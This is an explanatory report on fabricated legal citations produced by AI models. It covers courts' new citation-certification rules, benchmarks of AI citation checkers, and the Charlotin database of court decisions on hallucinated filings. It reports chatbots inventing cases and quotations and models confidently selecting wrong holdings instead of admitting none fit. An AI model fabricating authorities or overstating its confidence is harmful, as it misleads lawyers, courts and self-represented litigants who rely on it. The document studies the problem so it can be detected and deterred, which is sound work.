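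Some of these penalties work against only one side. Dismissing an appeal punishes the party who brought it but gives the other party the result it wants. If the party that won in the trial court cites fake cases to defend its victory, the Tenth Circuit will have to strike the brief or impose monetary or disciplinary sanctions instead.

The Denver court may sanction the lawyer who signed, the client or both. Under Rule 11, a judge cannot fine a represented party for the lawyer's unfounded legal arguments. RAPSI's account of the Denver rule mentions no such limit.

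News reports don't make clear whether the certificate is required only when a filer has used AI. Under the September draft, filers would have had to certify a document if they had prepared it with AI, according to the Ukrainian news site Internet UA. Henderson likewise describes the final rule as covering filings "that use artificial intelligence", but then, like RAPSI, describes a certificate about all cited authorities. If the certificate is required only after AI use, a lawyer who files without one can say that no AI was involved, and the court would again have to determine whether it was, which took so much effort in *Ayinde* and *Fletcher*.

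### Powers the court had already used

The Tenth Circuit could punish false citations without the new rule. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the court upheld a ruling against the plaintiff, Moore, in a discrimination case. It said it would otherwise have dismissed the appeal for misuse of generative AI, and it ordered sworn verification of the citations in Moore's future filings.

Two months later the court ordered lawyer Kusmin Linda Amarsingh to pay her opponent $1,000 for citing nonexistent cases from ChatGPT. Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026) reports that the judges relied on the existing prohibition on frivolous arguments. They called her failings "quite serious" but declined to dismiss her appeal. They also considered it a fundamental duty of lawyers to check that the cases they cite exist and say what the brief claims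 they say.

Chris Wolpert, the court's clerk, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings but that the court kept seeing AI-assisted documents that nobody had checked properly. He thus conceded most of the redundancy argument that Grossman, Grimm and Brown made in 2023. The remaining argument for the rule is practical, that people will follow a duty more often if the court reminds them of it.

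The proposal met little resistance. The court took comments until October 18 and received a few, whereas the Fifth Circuit's list of commenters on its abandoned rule had 17 names. Lawyers may have changed their minds after three years of embarrassing cases, or found it hard to object to promising that their citations are real.

### Florida, Connecticut and Ontario

Florida's Supreme Court amended Rule 2.515, which governs signatures on court filings, on May 28, 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515*, identifies the new provision as 2.515(d)(2). Since June 15, lawyers in the state courts have had to certify that the rulings they cite exist and that their citations are accurate. Courts can penalize both lawyers and self-represented litigants for citing fake rulings, according to Rabb (2026), in *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations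 in Court Filings*.

Several of Florida's trial courts already had their own rules, many of which required filers to disclose AI use as well as certify their citations. The state's Supreme Court called those orders reasonable but said they had created "a patchwork of differing disclosure and certification obligations". Grossman and colleagues also preferred a single statewide rule, if courts wanted any rule.

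In July 2026, a federal appeals court used its own powers to reprimand the lawyer Anthony Sabatini. Mills cites the reprimand as an example of what lawyers face under Florida's new rule, but it is a poor example because that rule governs state courts. For the same reason, the reprimand is not evidence of whether Florida's rule works.

Connecticut's state judges adopted a rule requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants who use generative AI to independently verify any citations, legal authorities and evidence it produces. Those who do not may lose their case as a penalty (Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*).

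Ontario acted earlier than any of these. Since December 2024, a lawyer who files a factum (the Canadian term for a written argument) has had to include a statement certifying that the signer is satisfied that every authority cited is authentic. The statement does not mention AI.

| Court | Who is covered | What they must certify or verify | Quotations and holdings | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
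| Tenth Circuit (January 2027) | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | A human checked every authority | Both | Waived argument, struck filing, lost appeal, fine, opponent's costs or discipline |
| Florida (June 2026) | Lawyers must certify, and self-represented litigants also face sanctions | Authorities exist and the references are accurate | Possibly, as part of "accurate" | Sanctions chosen by the judge |
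| Connecticut (June 2026) | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Citations, authorities and evidence produced by AI (a duty to verify) | Not mentioned separately | Up to loss of the case |
| Ontario (December 2024) | Lawyers filing a factum | Authorities are authentic | Neither | The court's general powers |

The differences in the fourth column affect which errors each rule covers. No lawyer could truthfully have signed Ontario's statement for the brief in *Mata*. But Steven Howe could have signed it in *Farris*, because every source in his brief was real and only the quotations and descriptions were wrong. The Tenth Circuit's certificate would have covered those errors too.

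Whether a decision exists is a yes-or-no question, but lawyers often disagree about what a decision stands for. Requiring them to certify that every case "supports" the argument therefore makes it easier for an opponent to turn an ordinary dispute over a precedent into a request for sanctions. The Texas Lawbook article made a similar prediction about the Fifth Circuit's proposal. The Tenth Circuit can limit the problem by punishing only descriptions that no reasonable reader could defend, such as citing a decision as a reversal when the court had upheld the ruling.

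### Pennsylvania, Texas, California and Oklahoma

In Pennsylvania, a committee that advises the state's Supreme Court on AI has proposed a verification rule to keep "inaccurate, misleading, or fabricated information" out of filings, and the proposal was still under consideration in early November 2026 (Couloumbis (2026), in *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*).

Two neighboring federal trial courts in Texas have different rules on generative AI. The Eastern District revised its rule, effective December 2025, to stress that filers must check the accuracy of anything AI generates. The Northern District requires lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI on the first page of a brief, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. The Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from both courts, requires neither the accuracy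 check nor the disclosure.

In California, Santa Clara County Superior Court has a local rule, *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence*, that opens with long definitions. Its definition of generative AI extends to systems connected to proprietary databases, which sensibly covers products like CoCounsel but may also cover much of the research software that lawyers use every day. A rule that applies to every citation does not need to define generative AI.

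In November 2026, the county courts in Oklahoma County and Canadian County, Oklahoma, began requiring people to verify AI-drafted filings (Focal News' *Oklahoma and Canadian County Courts Impose New AI Verification Rules*). A lawyer there may therefore be subject to a county rule about AI in state court and the Tenth Circuit's certificate requirement in a federal appeal.

### What a certificate adds

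A verification rule requires filers to make sure their citations are correct, which a disclosure rule does not. Anyone with access to the sources can check the citations, but nobody could check whether filers in Canada's Federal Court who didn't disclose any AI use had in fact used it.

Some rules try to combine disclosure with verification. Judge Wang's order in Colorado, challenged in *Hessert*, requires disclosure and a promise that the cases are "actual non-fictitious" ones (District of Colorado, *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*). But only filers who used AI have to make that promise. The Fifth Circuit's abandoned certificate had the same gap, because a filer could satisfy it just by denying AI use (Strench, 2023).

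The most obvious advantage over Rule 11 is notice. Under Rule 11, the signature serves as the promise, and people sign things without thinking about what the signature means. Having to add a separate sentence about citations before filing reminds people to check them while a check can still prevent the error.

Certification also makes a breach easier to establish. Under the older powers, a judge has to decide whether the filer's inquiry was reasonable, and sometimes whether the filer acted in bad faith. When the filer has certified that every cited case exists, the judge can start from the fact that a cited case does not exist. Unless the rule requires bad faith, the filer's explanation then mainly affects the size of the penalty.

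A third advantage of verification rules is that the court need not prove AI use. This is a real advantage over disclosure rules but a small one over the courts' older powers, which did not require such proof in *Whiting* either. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* notes that the judges in that case easily applied existing rules to the conduct. They also held that a court can order lawyers to explain their AI use without intruding on privilege or work product, so a court can still ask about AI use when it matters.

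The certificate may also make a careless lawyer guilty of dishonesty. A lawyer who cites an invented case believing it is real does not breach the duty of candor. But a lawyer who certifies having checked the case, when they know nobody did, has made a knowingly false statement about their own conduct. This could deter the lawyers most worried about their licenses more than another fine would.

### A false certificate is easy to sign

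The objection to requiring a certificate is that someone who signs a brief without reading the cases will sign the certificate the same way. Peter LoDuca signed the *Mata* brief without reading the cases, and a certificate would probably not have stopped him. The certificate will also become less useful as a warning if it turns into a standard paragraph at the end of every template, next to the one about typeface and length.

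When a team drafts a filing and the certificate has to state only that "a human" checked the citations, each person can honestly believe that someone else did, as the two firms in *Lacey* believed of each other. Requiring the checker's name would help, because someone would have to ask who had checked the citations.

Some lawyers thought the Fifth Circuit's proposed human-review certificate required too little. In an emailed comment published by Courthouse News (2024), Gary Sasso of the law firm Carlton Fields called the proposal "almost worse than no policy at all". He complained that a lawyer could have ChatGPT write the whole brief and then ask a first-year associate to confirm that the cases exist and that the brief reports them accurately. Sasso is right that such a check does not replace legal judgment, but a rule against false citations does not have to guarantee a good argument, and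 the check would have caught most of the errors that have led to sanctions.

Ontario has had its requirement the longest, but there is little to learn from it yet. In *Ko v. Li*, in May 2025, about five months after the requirement took effect, Justice Myers of the Superior Court could not find cases that a lawyer had cited in a factum. The case shows only that the requirement does not prevent every fabrication. Nobody appears to have counted how often Ontario lawyers include the statement, or compared false citations before and after the requirement took effect. The court could easily count missing statements, since a clerk could see from the document whether the lawyer had signed one.

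### Links and attached copies

A certificate relies on the filer's word. Courts can also make citations easier for readers to check, for example by requiring a link to each authority. A judge or opponent would then click instead of searching, and might notice a false citation even if they hadn't suspected one. The brief in *Lacey* had 27 citations. If adding a link takes a minute, the lawyers would have needed about half an hour, and State Farm's lawyers, Wilner and any later reader would each have saved time.

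In *Ko v. Li*, the lawyer's factum contained links, but those for the suspect cases led to an unrelated decision or an error page. The links did not prevent the filing, but anyone who clicked them could see the problem. A link to a real case is less revealing, because the reader still has to find the passage to check a quotation. Requiring a page or paragraph number with each link would shorten that search.

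A link to Westlaw or Lexis is useless to someone without a subscription, so a fair rule would require a link to a free source where one exists. Canadian lawyers can do this fairly easily through CanLII, a free national database of decisions. American lawyers can often link to CourtListener, and federal courts provide their opinions for free through PACER, their electronic records system. Unpublished state decisions are harder to find for free.

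For those, attached copies make more sense. Federal appeals courts already require a party who cites an unpublished federal decision to supply a copy if no publicly accessible database has it. In the federal courts of New York City, a lawyer facing a self-represented litigant must provide copies of cited cases that are unpublished or available only in computer databases. Both requirements exist because it is unfair to argue from a case that the other side cannot read, and neither was a response to AI.

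A copy of an opinion is weaker proof than a link to an official source, because a chatbot can invent the opinion as well as the citation, as ChatGPT did in *Mata*. Anyone who read those invented opinions, however, could see that they were fabricated.

Both measures move the work of checking citations from readers to the filer, which is reasonable when the filer is a firm with a research department. The work is harder for a person without a lawyer, who may be using a phone, and impossible for a prisoner without internet access. Either may have to leave out a helpful case that appears only in a paid database, because they cannot confirm what it says. Courts could exempt prisoners from providing links and let anyone without access ask the clerk's office to check a citation, though taxpayers would bear some of the cost of those checks.

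The penalties also affect litigants unequally. If the court strikes a represented party's brief, the lawyer can apologize and write a new one, but a self-represented litigant who certifies a chatbot's citations in good faith could lose the appeal and have nobody to take over. The Tenth Circuit's list includes both mild and severe penalties, so the effect depends largely on which ones the judges choose first.

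Software that looks up citations automatically could lower the cost for everyone, if it is accurate enough.

### Why federal rule-making has stalled

A nationwide federal rule would remove the differences among these courts, but none is close to being adopted. Misuse of AI was a leading topic when the federal judiciary's leaders met in September 2026 (Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*). Even so, officials have been moving toward shelving their main AI rules project. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* attributes the delay to worries about burdening lawyers, the slow pace of rule-making compared with the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI.

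That project seems to be mainly about evidence, which raises different questions from citations. The best-known proposal is a new Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which a judicial committee published for comment in August 2025. If a party offers a machine's output, such as a program's estimate of a car's speed from a video, without an expert to explain it, the rule would require the output to meet the same reliability standards as an expert's testimony.

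An evidence rule has to define which machines it covers, or it could apply to everything from a breath test to a spreadsheet. A judge also cannot easily tell whether a machine's output is right, because it may depend on training data and code that the developer keeps secret. A citation is much simpler to check because the judge can look up the decision and read it, whatever software the lawyer used.

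Two of the three reasons for the delay apply only weakly to a citation rule. It needs no definition of AI if it covers every citation, and it will not go out of date when the technology changes. The concern about burdens still applies, but lawyers already have to read the cases they cite, so a lawyer who does so would need to add little more than a sentence and perhaps some links. Connecticut's rule also covers AI-generated evidence, which is a harder problem.

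Changing the national rules is also slow by design and usually takes about three years. A proposed change passes through several committees and the Supreme Court, and Congress then has months to block it. A single appeals court can act much faster. The Tenth Circuit published its draft in September 2026 and approved the final rule about two months later.

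## LePhantomCite: a test of automatic citation checking

The new verification rules leave the checking to people, who may have dozens of citations to look up. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether AI could do some of it. They planted errors in passages from real legal briefs and counted how many of the errors AI systems found. They called the collection of passages LePhantomCite, short for "legal phantom citation".

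The paper also examines whether anyone will need an automatic citation checker for long. If newer models stop inventing cases, the problem could go away without new rules or software.

### Do newer models invent fewer cases?

Liu and colleagues collected filings with AI-generated false citations and worked backward to write 92 prompts that could have produced them. One is a request for an objection, with supporting cases, to a judge's recommendation that a woman pay the court's filing fees. They gave the prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Each had once been the default for free users, who include many litigants without lawyers.

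The eight versions produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed, or if the volume and page belonged to a case with a different name. About 25 percent of the citations from GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent with a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers did not check whether the real cases supported the arguments, so the full error rates would be higher.

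Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. Each additional citation is another opportunity for an error. If every citation has an independent 1.23 percent chance of being false, a brief with 20 citations has a 22 percent chance of containing at least one false citation, and a brief with 40 has a 39 percent chance. At GPT-5.1's rate, the chance for 20 citations is 74 percent. False citations probably cluster in certain briefs, so the share of briefs affected would be lower than these figures.

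Free users no longer get GPT-5.1. In August 2026, a new default replaced their previous one, GPT-5.5 Instant, which was already newer than GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Nobody appears to have published results for the 92 prompts on any model after GPT-5.1.

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which put questions from 500 Thai court cases to 33 models and checked whether the sections of law they cited existed. Working from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2 percent. The highest rate was 53 percent, from a small model that anyone can download.

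Thai statutes are an easier test than American case law. A statute's sections are numbered in order, so a wrong guess will often match a real section, while a guessed volume and page will rarely match the case name. The best models in the Thai test are also not necessarily the ones people get for free. And a real section can still be irrelevant. Even when the leading models could search the law, only 39 to 61 percent of the sections they cited were ones the court had relied on, although many of the others were related.

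In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that web search did not solve the problem either. They held conversations with models about law, medicine, academic research and computer code, reusing many of the legal questions that Magesh and colleagues had put to commercial research tools. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated in about 30 percent of cases across the four subjects. It often cited a real source for a claim the source did not contain. Anthropic has released stronger models since that February 2026 test.

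### Five kinds of error

To build LePhantomCite, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 passages from 245 briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They inserted errors into half of the passages. They then added 300 statements by older language models about what a case had decided, checked each one in Westlaw, and found that only 42 were right. The resulting 1,300 passages contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are false.

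| Error | How the researchers made it | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Replaced the volume, the reporter and the page | "133 S. Ct. 1017" becomes "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" | 158 |
| Wrong case name | Mixed the name of one real case with the citation of another | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338, becomes *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 | 189 |
| Wrong page | Changed the page cited within the right case | "830 F.3d at 514" becomes "830 F.3d at 511" | 177 |
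| False quotation | Swapped one or two words for synonyms | "falls within those carve-outs" becomes "resides within those exclusions" | 167 |
| Misrepresented authority | Changed what the case decided, or used a model's false statement about it | A ruling about parole officials acting under a District of Columbia law becomes one about officials acting under the Eighth Amendment | 416 |

The researchers based these categories on errors in real filings. In a Colorado lawsuit, for example, a plaintiff attributed a false quotation to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a leading case on sanctions.

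If a brief cited the same case several times, the researchers changed the name or citation everywhere it appeared, so that a checker couldn't spot the error just by noticing an inconsistency within the brief.

The planted errors differ from real ones in ways that could distort the results. The nonexistent citations use invented law reports, such as a fourth series of the California Reporter, so a program with a list of real law reports could catch them without looking up any case. ChatGPT's *Varghese* citation named a real report, so it more closely resembles the wrong-name errors. The false quotations, however, are much subtler than the long invented passage in *Lacey*.

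### How the checking agent works

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching a database, and use each result to choose the next one. Liu and colleagues built an agent that takes up to 30 actions per passage, one at a time. It lists every citation, quotation and claim about what a case decided, and marks each as pending, verified or hallucinated. After each action, it updates the list and chooses the action most likely to settle what is still uncertain.

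For each case, the agent first enters the volume and page into CourtListener's lookup tool. If there is no match, it searches CourtListener by name, and then the web. Once it finds the case, it downloads the opinion and searches for a few distinctive words from the quotation. If the text has page numbers, it also checks that the words are on the cited page. To check a claim about what the court decided, it has to read part of the opinion. Finally, it returns a list of the citations, quotations and sentences it flags as false.

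One passage cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished 2006 ruling (Westlaw number 2006 WL 644442). CourtListener's lookup found nothing, but a web search then found a document from another federal court that cited the case by the same number. Google Scholar had no copy, but the agent correctly concluded that the case was real.

A citation in another document is weaker evidence that a case exists than the case itself. It was good enough here because the document came from a lawsuit with a 2014 case number, years before ChatGPT. Fake cases now spread from one document to another, as some of those in *Mata* did, so an agent that relies on citations in other documents could approve a fake.

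### What the agent caught

The researchers tested several models on 390 of the passages. GPT-5 found the most errors. Its recall, the share of real errors it flagged, was 84.4 percent when it worked as an agent and 58.2 percent when it had to judge the passages without searching.

They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on the Claude Opus 4.8 model with access to CourtListener and the web. Claude Code missed more errors but raised far fewer false alarms.

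| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citations found | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case names found | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pages found | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| False quotations found | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented authorities found | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors found (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Flags that were real errors (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |

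GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per passage and reached the 30-step limit on 29.5 percent of passages. It wasted some of those steps by looking up the same citation more than once, which it did on 39.7 percent of passages.

The passages average about 3.5 citations, so the agent took roughly four steps per citation. At that pace, the 27-citation brief in *Lacey* would need about 120 steps. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

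Some citations that GPT-5 seemed to have flagged wrongly did contain mistakes, made by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs. One lawyer had cited volume 216 of the Federal Reporter instead of volume 276. The researchers found more than ten such errors and corrected their answer key. A flagged citation is therefore not evidence that anyone used AI.

### Why most alarms could be false

A checker could achieve perfect recall by flagging everything, so its precision matters too. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. The F1 score combines the two measures:

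F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The result is always closer to the lower of the two, so a checker needs both to score well. If a report gives only the recall and the F1 score, the formula can be turned around to find the precision:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.408

This matches the 40.8 percent that Liu and colleagues report. They counted a flag as correct if the flagged text, which could be a citation, a quotation or a sentence about what a case decided, contained a planted error or was part of one. So about six in ten of the passages GPT-5 flagged had nothing wrong with them.

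In a real court, a larger share of the agent's flags would probably be false alarms, because most filings contain far fewer false citations than the benchmark. Among 1,000 citations at the benchmark's rate, 246 would be false, and the agent would catch 208 of them. If those were 40.8 percent of its flags, and assuming for simplicity that each citation can receive only one flag, it would also flag 301 of the 754 genuine citations, or about 40 percent.

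Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 citations are false. The agent catches about eight of them, but it also flags 40 percent of the 990 genuine ones, or 396 citations. Only about 2 percent of the citations it flags are false.

| Share of citations that are false | Real alarms, GPT-5 agent | Real alarms, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (the benchmark) | 41% | 76% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

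These estimates are rough because a checker can flag the same citation several times, in which case it flags fewer than 40 percent of genuine citations. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, measured false alarms on genuine citations more directly. In court opinions, the rate ranged from 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 43.7 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Even at 4.1 percent, if one citation in 100 is false and the checker catches every false one, only about one in five alarms would point to a false citation.

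A checker with many false alarms can still save work for someone who would otherwise look up every citation. In the example with 10 false citations, a lawyer would check about 400 citations instead of 1,000, but would miss two of the false ones. A court that normally checks only suspicious-looking citations would have more work. No judge should accuse a lawyer of misconduct because of a flag alone.

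### Does the case support the argument?

The GPT-5 agent was worst at catching wrong page numbers. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (May 2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson reported that it caught only 18.2 percent of them in an earlier run. They blamed the free databases, which often leave out official page numbers, not the model's ability.

Verma's experiment suggests that the models are also part of the problem. Verma took real citations from court opinions and briefs and either replaced the cited case with an unrelated one or changed only the page number. The models had to say whether each citation supported the point. They did not have to search, because the prompt included the text of any page cited.

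The 14 model setups caught 93 to 100 percent of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 percent of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent of those in briefs. They tended to accept a page if it discussed the right topic. GPT-5.4, with extra time to reason, still missed 40 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions and 18 percent in briefs. Some of those pages may have supported the point anyway, since three legal analysts disagreed with 12 to 16 percent of Verma's labels in a small sample, but that disagreement is too small to explain most of the misses.

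A wrong page number is a minor error compared with an invented case. But catching a wrong page number takes the same skill as catching a misrepresented authority. The checker must notice that a passage on the right subject does not say what the lawyer claims.

### When none of the answers is right

A model may also be asked to find support for a legal argument when no available case supports it. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether models would report this.

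Demir used CaseHOLD, a collection of passages from American court opinions. In each passage, a judge cites a case and gives its holding, a summary of what it decided, in parentheses. Each CaseHOLD question leaves out the holding and lists five options, one of which is correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Every question also had a sixth option, "none of these".

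One passage said that a court should not invent a remedy just because it looked better in hindsight. The replacement holding also mentioned remedies but was about whether people had sought them in time. All six generative models selected the replacement.

When the right holding was missing, the six generative models still picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of questions. This fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation that developers' scoring methods reward guessing. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir also asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to rate its confidence. When it wrongly picked a holding, its stated confidence averaged 91 percent.

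Demir compared these models with four cheaper ones called decision models. A decision model is built on a language model, but it gives a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. A user can then decide how high the probability must be before relying on the result. The company TypeSafe released the first decision model, Jev, in September 2026.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Said "none" when one was right | Cost per 1,000 questions |
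|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% | $0.659 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% | $0.084 |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | $0.012 |
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | $0.035 |

Jev was the most cautious of the ten models, but it rejected about one in four correct holdings. A lawyer using it would have to recheck many cases that were fine. The cheapest decision model, Perplexity's pplx-decider, was as accurate as Gemini on the original CaseHOLD questions at 1/55 of the cost, but it was less likely than Gemini to answer that no holding fit.

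Using two models together worked better. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed, and sent the other questions to a person. This cut wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of all questions but raised needless reviews from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. For every 1,000 questions, that means 90 fewer wrong citations and 97 more needless reviews. The trade is worthwhile if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a needless review, and it does far more harm than that to a lawyer who could lose a case or a license over it.

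The test has limits. Demir used mostly inexpensive models, gave the generative ones little time to reason, and showed every model only the passage that cited the case. A checker that can read the cited decision has more information.

### The cases a checker cannot read

An automatic checker also needs access to the cited law. CourtListener's lookup tool did not recognize 2,854 of the 27,949 citations (about 10 percent) in the briefs that Liu and colleagues originally collected, even though lawyers had written these briefs before ChatGPT was released. Most of the unrecognized citations used Westlaw or Lexis numbers.

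The test passages included 132 genuine citations that the tool did not recognize. An agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of them as false. GPT-5 flagged 25 percent and Claude Code 10.9 percent, because they more often checked other sources before deciding. Claude Code searched for the text of the decision, which could show that a case was real but not that its Westlaw number was correct.

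Free copies of decisions also often lack page numbers, which originally came from commercial publishers' printed volumes. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

Canada does better, but mainly for human readers. An Ontario human rights tribunal said that checking a citation takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But Liu and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, CanLII did not allow AI agents to use it, so an automatic checker could not use it either.

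They want American courts to publish free, official versions of all their decisions. They argue that if courts only keep raising penalties, people without lawyers may give up on AI, while firms with database subscriptions go on using it safely. Their case is strongest for unpublished decisions and page numbers, because anyone can already use CourtListener to confirm that most published cases exist. Free access would also not help a person who reads a decision but cannot tell whether it supports their legal argument, and Verma's results suggest that AI models will often get that wrong too.

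### Software in the courts

No court appears to have announced that it runs citation-checking software on incoming filings, although Judges Neals and Wingate had such software for their own drafts.

Los Angeles County has come closest. It worked with Stanford University to introduce AI tools that look for defects in default judgments, which are rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. The tools do not check citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen citations in a similar way, at or before filing, so that clerks can spend less time on fake cases and more time helping people without lawyers.

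The test results suggest checking first whether each case exists and has the right name, since the GPT-5 agent caught every error of those two kinds. A court's electronic filing system could look up each citation and prompt the filer for a copy of any case it did not find. An honest filer could then resolve a false alarm in a few minutes. Judge Castel made the same request of the *Mata* lawyers, but only six weeks after they had filed the brief.

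## The Charlotin database: have the measures worked?

Courts have tried fines, suspensions, disclosure rules and certificates. Knowing whether any of these reduced false citations requires counting those citations. The largest count is the AI Hallucination Cases database, which Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps on his website. It had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

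The database is the best public record of who gets caught and how courts respond. But the number of people caught can rise or fall whether or not filers are becoming more careful.

### What Charlotin counts

Charlotin started the database in April 2025, when he was teaching about the limits of language models and noticed how little data there was on hallucinations. Robert reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details.

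Each entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing. Charlotin generally requires the court to have found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough. He makes some exceptions for decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, and calls this "a judgment call". He leaves out fake citations with no apparent connection to AI.

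Not every entry records a sanction. In a version of the database from early 2026, 21 of the 50 newest entries recorded a warning, and only three listed a sum of money. The 50 included *Gharavi v. Google*, in which the judge blamed a nonexistent case on a lawyer's reliance on Bloomberg Law and refused to impose sanctions. Some disputes also appear more than once because the court issued more than one decision about false citations.

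The database depends on what Charlotin and his contributors can find. One contributor supplied nine of those 50 entries, so the count could drop if a few people lost interest. Charlotin told Robert that he covers American courts especially well, since their records are easier to get.

Even in the United States, Charlotin's database probably misses many state cases. State and local courts handle more than 90 percent of American civil litigation, according to Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. But when the UNC Law Library checked the database in June 2026, only about 340 of its 1,058 American cases came from state courts. The library also counted the decisions that the two big commercial databases had flagged for suspected fake citations, and found 889 in Lexis and 797 in Westlaw. The three lists use different criteria but give a similar rough estimate of how often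 courts have written about the problem.

### Who and what is in it

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, and counted 2,184 entries. Of these, 1,492 (68 percent) were from the United States, and the rest were from dozens of other countries.

Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the American entries, or 59 percent, and lawyers for 587, or 39 percent. About 20 entries involved only other people, such as judges and expert witnesses. Self-represented litigants also make up most of Lee's separate British list, but he warns that his figures do not show which group makes more errors.

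Comparing the groups requires knowing how many documents each files. Self-represented people bring about one in six federal civil lawsuits, so their 59 percent share looks high. However, the database also covers state courts, where more people go without a lawyer, and Shah and Levy's one-in-six figure excludes prisoners, who often represent themselves.

The 50 newest entries in the early 2026 version illustrate the types of error. The counts total more than 50 because one decision can involve several types.

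| Type of error | Entries out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Fabricated case or other material | 47 |
| Misrepresented case or other source | 17 |
| False quotation | 10 |
| Overturned case cited as good law | 2 |

Misrepresentation was more common in the whole database. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters listed in October 2026, or 42 percent, involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. The true share may be higher, because misrepresentations are harder to spot than nonexistent cases.

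Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, and a payment in 158. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These sums include opponents' legal fees as well as fines.

### Did the number of cases fall in 2026?

Two recent accounts of the database seem to contradict each other. Demir wrote in an October 2026 paper that "the cases keep growing" and that 1,264 of the 2,203 matters came from 2026. In November, Henderson reported that Charlotin had found a decrease in 2026.

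Robert's interview with Charlotin explains the difference. It gives his count for each quarter of 2026:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| January to March | 462 |
| April to June | 435 |
| July to September | 376 |
| October to late November | 117 |

These add up to 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 total from before 2026. Demir's figures leave 939, so the two sources agree almost exactly. Courts issued more of these decisions in the first eleven months of 2026 than in all previous years combined. Charlotin described a decrease from one quarter of 2026 to the next, so Henderson's summary is misleading if it makes readers think 2026 had fewer cases than 2025.

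The number of recorded cases has risen steeply since 2023. Vaquill counted four American entries involving lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from the first nine and a half months of 2026. Burton's older and smaller count in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, which includes self-represented litigants, had nine American cases from 2023, 34 from 2024 and 299 from 2025, with more than two months of that year left.

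Even the decline within 2026 may not be real, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The early 2026 version of the database had 912 entries, at least 50 of them from January 2026, so at most 862 were from before 2026. In November the database had 944 from before 2026, so at least 82 of those were added later.

Late additions could easily erase the decline. In May 2026, Charlotin said that cases had reached "a plateau of around 350, 400 decisions a quarter", according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. By November, his count for the first quarter was 462, which is 16 to 32 percent higher. He gave the third-quarter figure of 376 roughly eight weeks after that quarter ended, about the same stage as his May remark. If it grows by the same proportion, it will reach 434 to 496, leaving little or no decline since the start of the year. This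 estimate is rough because his May figure was approximate.

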